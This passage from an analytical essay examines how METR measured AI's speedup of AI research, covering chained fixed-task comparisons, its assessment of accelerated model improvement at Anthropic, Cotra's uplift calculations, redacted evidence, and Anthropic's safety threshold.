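| Fable 5 | 4.4 | 8 |
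| Successor | 3 | 4 |

The first experiment gives 8/4.4, or 1.8x, and the next gives 8/4, or 2x. Multiplying them gives 3.6x. But the successor is 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6 at reaching the easier target and 7.5 times as fast at reaching the harder one, so 3.6x is wrong for both. METR could avoid the problem by keeping the original target, but this would work only until new models reach it so quickly that the time people spend reading the instructions dominates the result.

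At that point METR would need a harder task, and the chain would join speedups on different kinds of work. Economists have a similar problem with price indices when people start buying different goods. PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks* notes that METR drew on the theory of these indices in its work on old and new tasks. Statisticians can update a basket of goods because they observe what people buy, but a chain of fixed tasks isn't tied to what researchers do. Even a perfectly measured chain could therefore gradually stop reflecting the value of their work.

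Errors also accumulate. If METR runs four comparisons, each finding 1.8x with an interval that extends a factor of 1.3 in either direction, the product is 10.5x. If the errors are independent, its interval runs from about 6x to 18x. A consistent bias is worse because it doesn't average out. If every task favours the newer model by 10%, the chain overstates the total gain by 46%.

A chain of comparisons that starts with Opus 4.6 still includes no comparison with working without AI. Starting it with the first trial's 0.84x would not help, because that figure came from older models and from experts working on their own code. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long each task would take an unaided person in 2022, then timing people who use each new model. It estimates that testing 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost around $10,000 per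 model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in valuable fields, which is cheap by the standards of these experiments. But the baseline would be a guess, as it was in METR's transcript study, and any error in it would affect every later figure.

The pilot is at least firmer evidence than METR's previous comparison between models. In a tabletop exercise that Kwa described for METR (2026) in March, staff imagined working with agents whose time horizon was 17 times as long as that of February's models. Most of them guessed that they would get three to five times as much done. From the lower guess, Kwa derived a rough rule:

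speedup ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

By this rule, a 1.8x speedup would correspond to a time horizon about 4.6 times as long. Kwa did not want to rely much on the number, since the players may have been optimistic. But a series of fixed-task experiments could test such rules, and a reliable rule would let METR estimate part of AI's uplift from evaluations without participants.

### Judging Anthropic against its own past

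METR also needed to know how much AI was speeding up a whole company, where it could not realistically withhold AI from a random half of the staff. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration of research well before full automation. It recommended that Anthropic report evidence besides its staff survey.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a much wider range of evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,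 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, and Anthropic's analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

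This comparison assumes the old rate of improvement would otherwise have continued. Chen and Stratton could check a similar assumption against firms that had not yet adopted AI, but every leading AI company has adopted it.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the index, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would presumably exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

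Much of the case that the pace has changed also rests on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to defend when recent internal models are included.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Ruling out that cause does not establish the 80% figure, and METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

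In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's two figures that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x, while attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives 1.8x. The difference is small compared with METR's range of 1.3x to 3x.

None of these figures measures researcher uplift, which Kwa had put above 2x in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much larger researcher uplift would have to be than the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

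Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to advance by more than the overall pace does. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and let a be the overall acceleration. Then methods must improve faster by a factor of

1 + (a − 1)/s

For a doubling, this is 3x if methods accounted for half of earlier progress and 2.5x if they accounted for two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

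Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important in a Cobb-Douglas model, the kind that Kwa used for code. If experimental computing power does not grow any faster than before, researchers' effective labour then has to rise by the square of the increase in methods. These are the results of applying both steps to METR's central estimate and to the ends of its range, if AI caused all of the acceleration:

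| Overall acceleration | Uplift needed if methods were two-thirds of earlier progress | Uplift needed if methods were half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 2x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 3x | 16x | 25x |

Cotra estimates 4x to 9x after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. She then raises the figure to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.

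Cotra notes that 10x fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who claimed about 12x with internal models. The agreement is weak support for either number, because squaring turns METR's fairly wide range into a very wide one that would have included almost any answer the staff gave. Self-reports were also far off in METR's first trial.

Cotra's 10x figure and Kwa's estimate conflict less than they seem to. Kwa considered only coding agents and used code from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's figure covers every way AI helps researchers and includes several months of newer models. However, Cotra's figure was inferred from benchmark scores rather than measured by timing researchers at work.

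### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence, and it provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

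METR released the data from both productivity trials, so outsiders could rerun the equations and argue about them. But with the Anthropic assessment, readers can examine only the index and have to trust METR on most of the rest, including, as Cotra notes, its reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, which is plausible given how important METR says the unpublished evidence is. However, METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

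News coverage left out some of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for improvement on well-specified tasks, and Lorica cautions that it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x includes values well below and well above 2x. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra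 thought it already had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had also looked back at the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

### Where the redesign stands

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a redesigned trial of developers working on their own projects. The fixed-task pilot is the newest entry in METR's list of research notes, and its home page still features the trial from early 2025.

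METR has instead pursued the approaches that let everyone keep AI. Besides the survey and the evaluations of agents working alone, it has studied public records of progress. In April it classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had increased the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can show a change in a whole field's pace, but not how long a particular developer would have taken without AI.

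METR could also return to developers' own work and repeat the pilot's comparison there, randomly assigning an older or a newer model to each issue they submit. Developers would have much less incentive to hold tasks back. By the same calculation as for the earlier trials, a developer who values an hour at $100 would need $82 an hour to submit a task on which losing AI makes them ten times slower. They would need only $29 an hour to submit one on which the older model makes them 1.8 times slower, so even the second trial's $50 would be enough. Such a trial would test the models on large, familiar codebases, where METR first found a slowdown, but it could not show whether developers there were now faster than they would be without AI.
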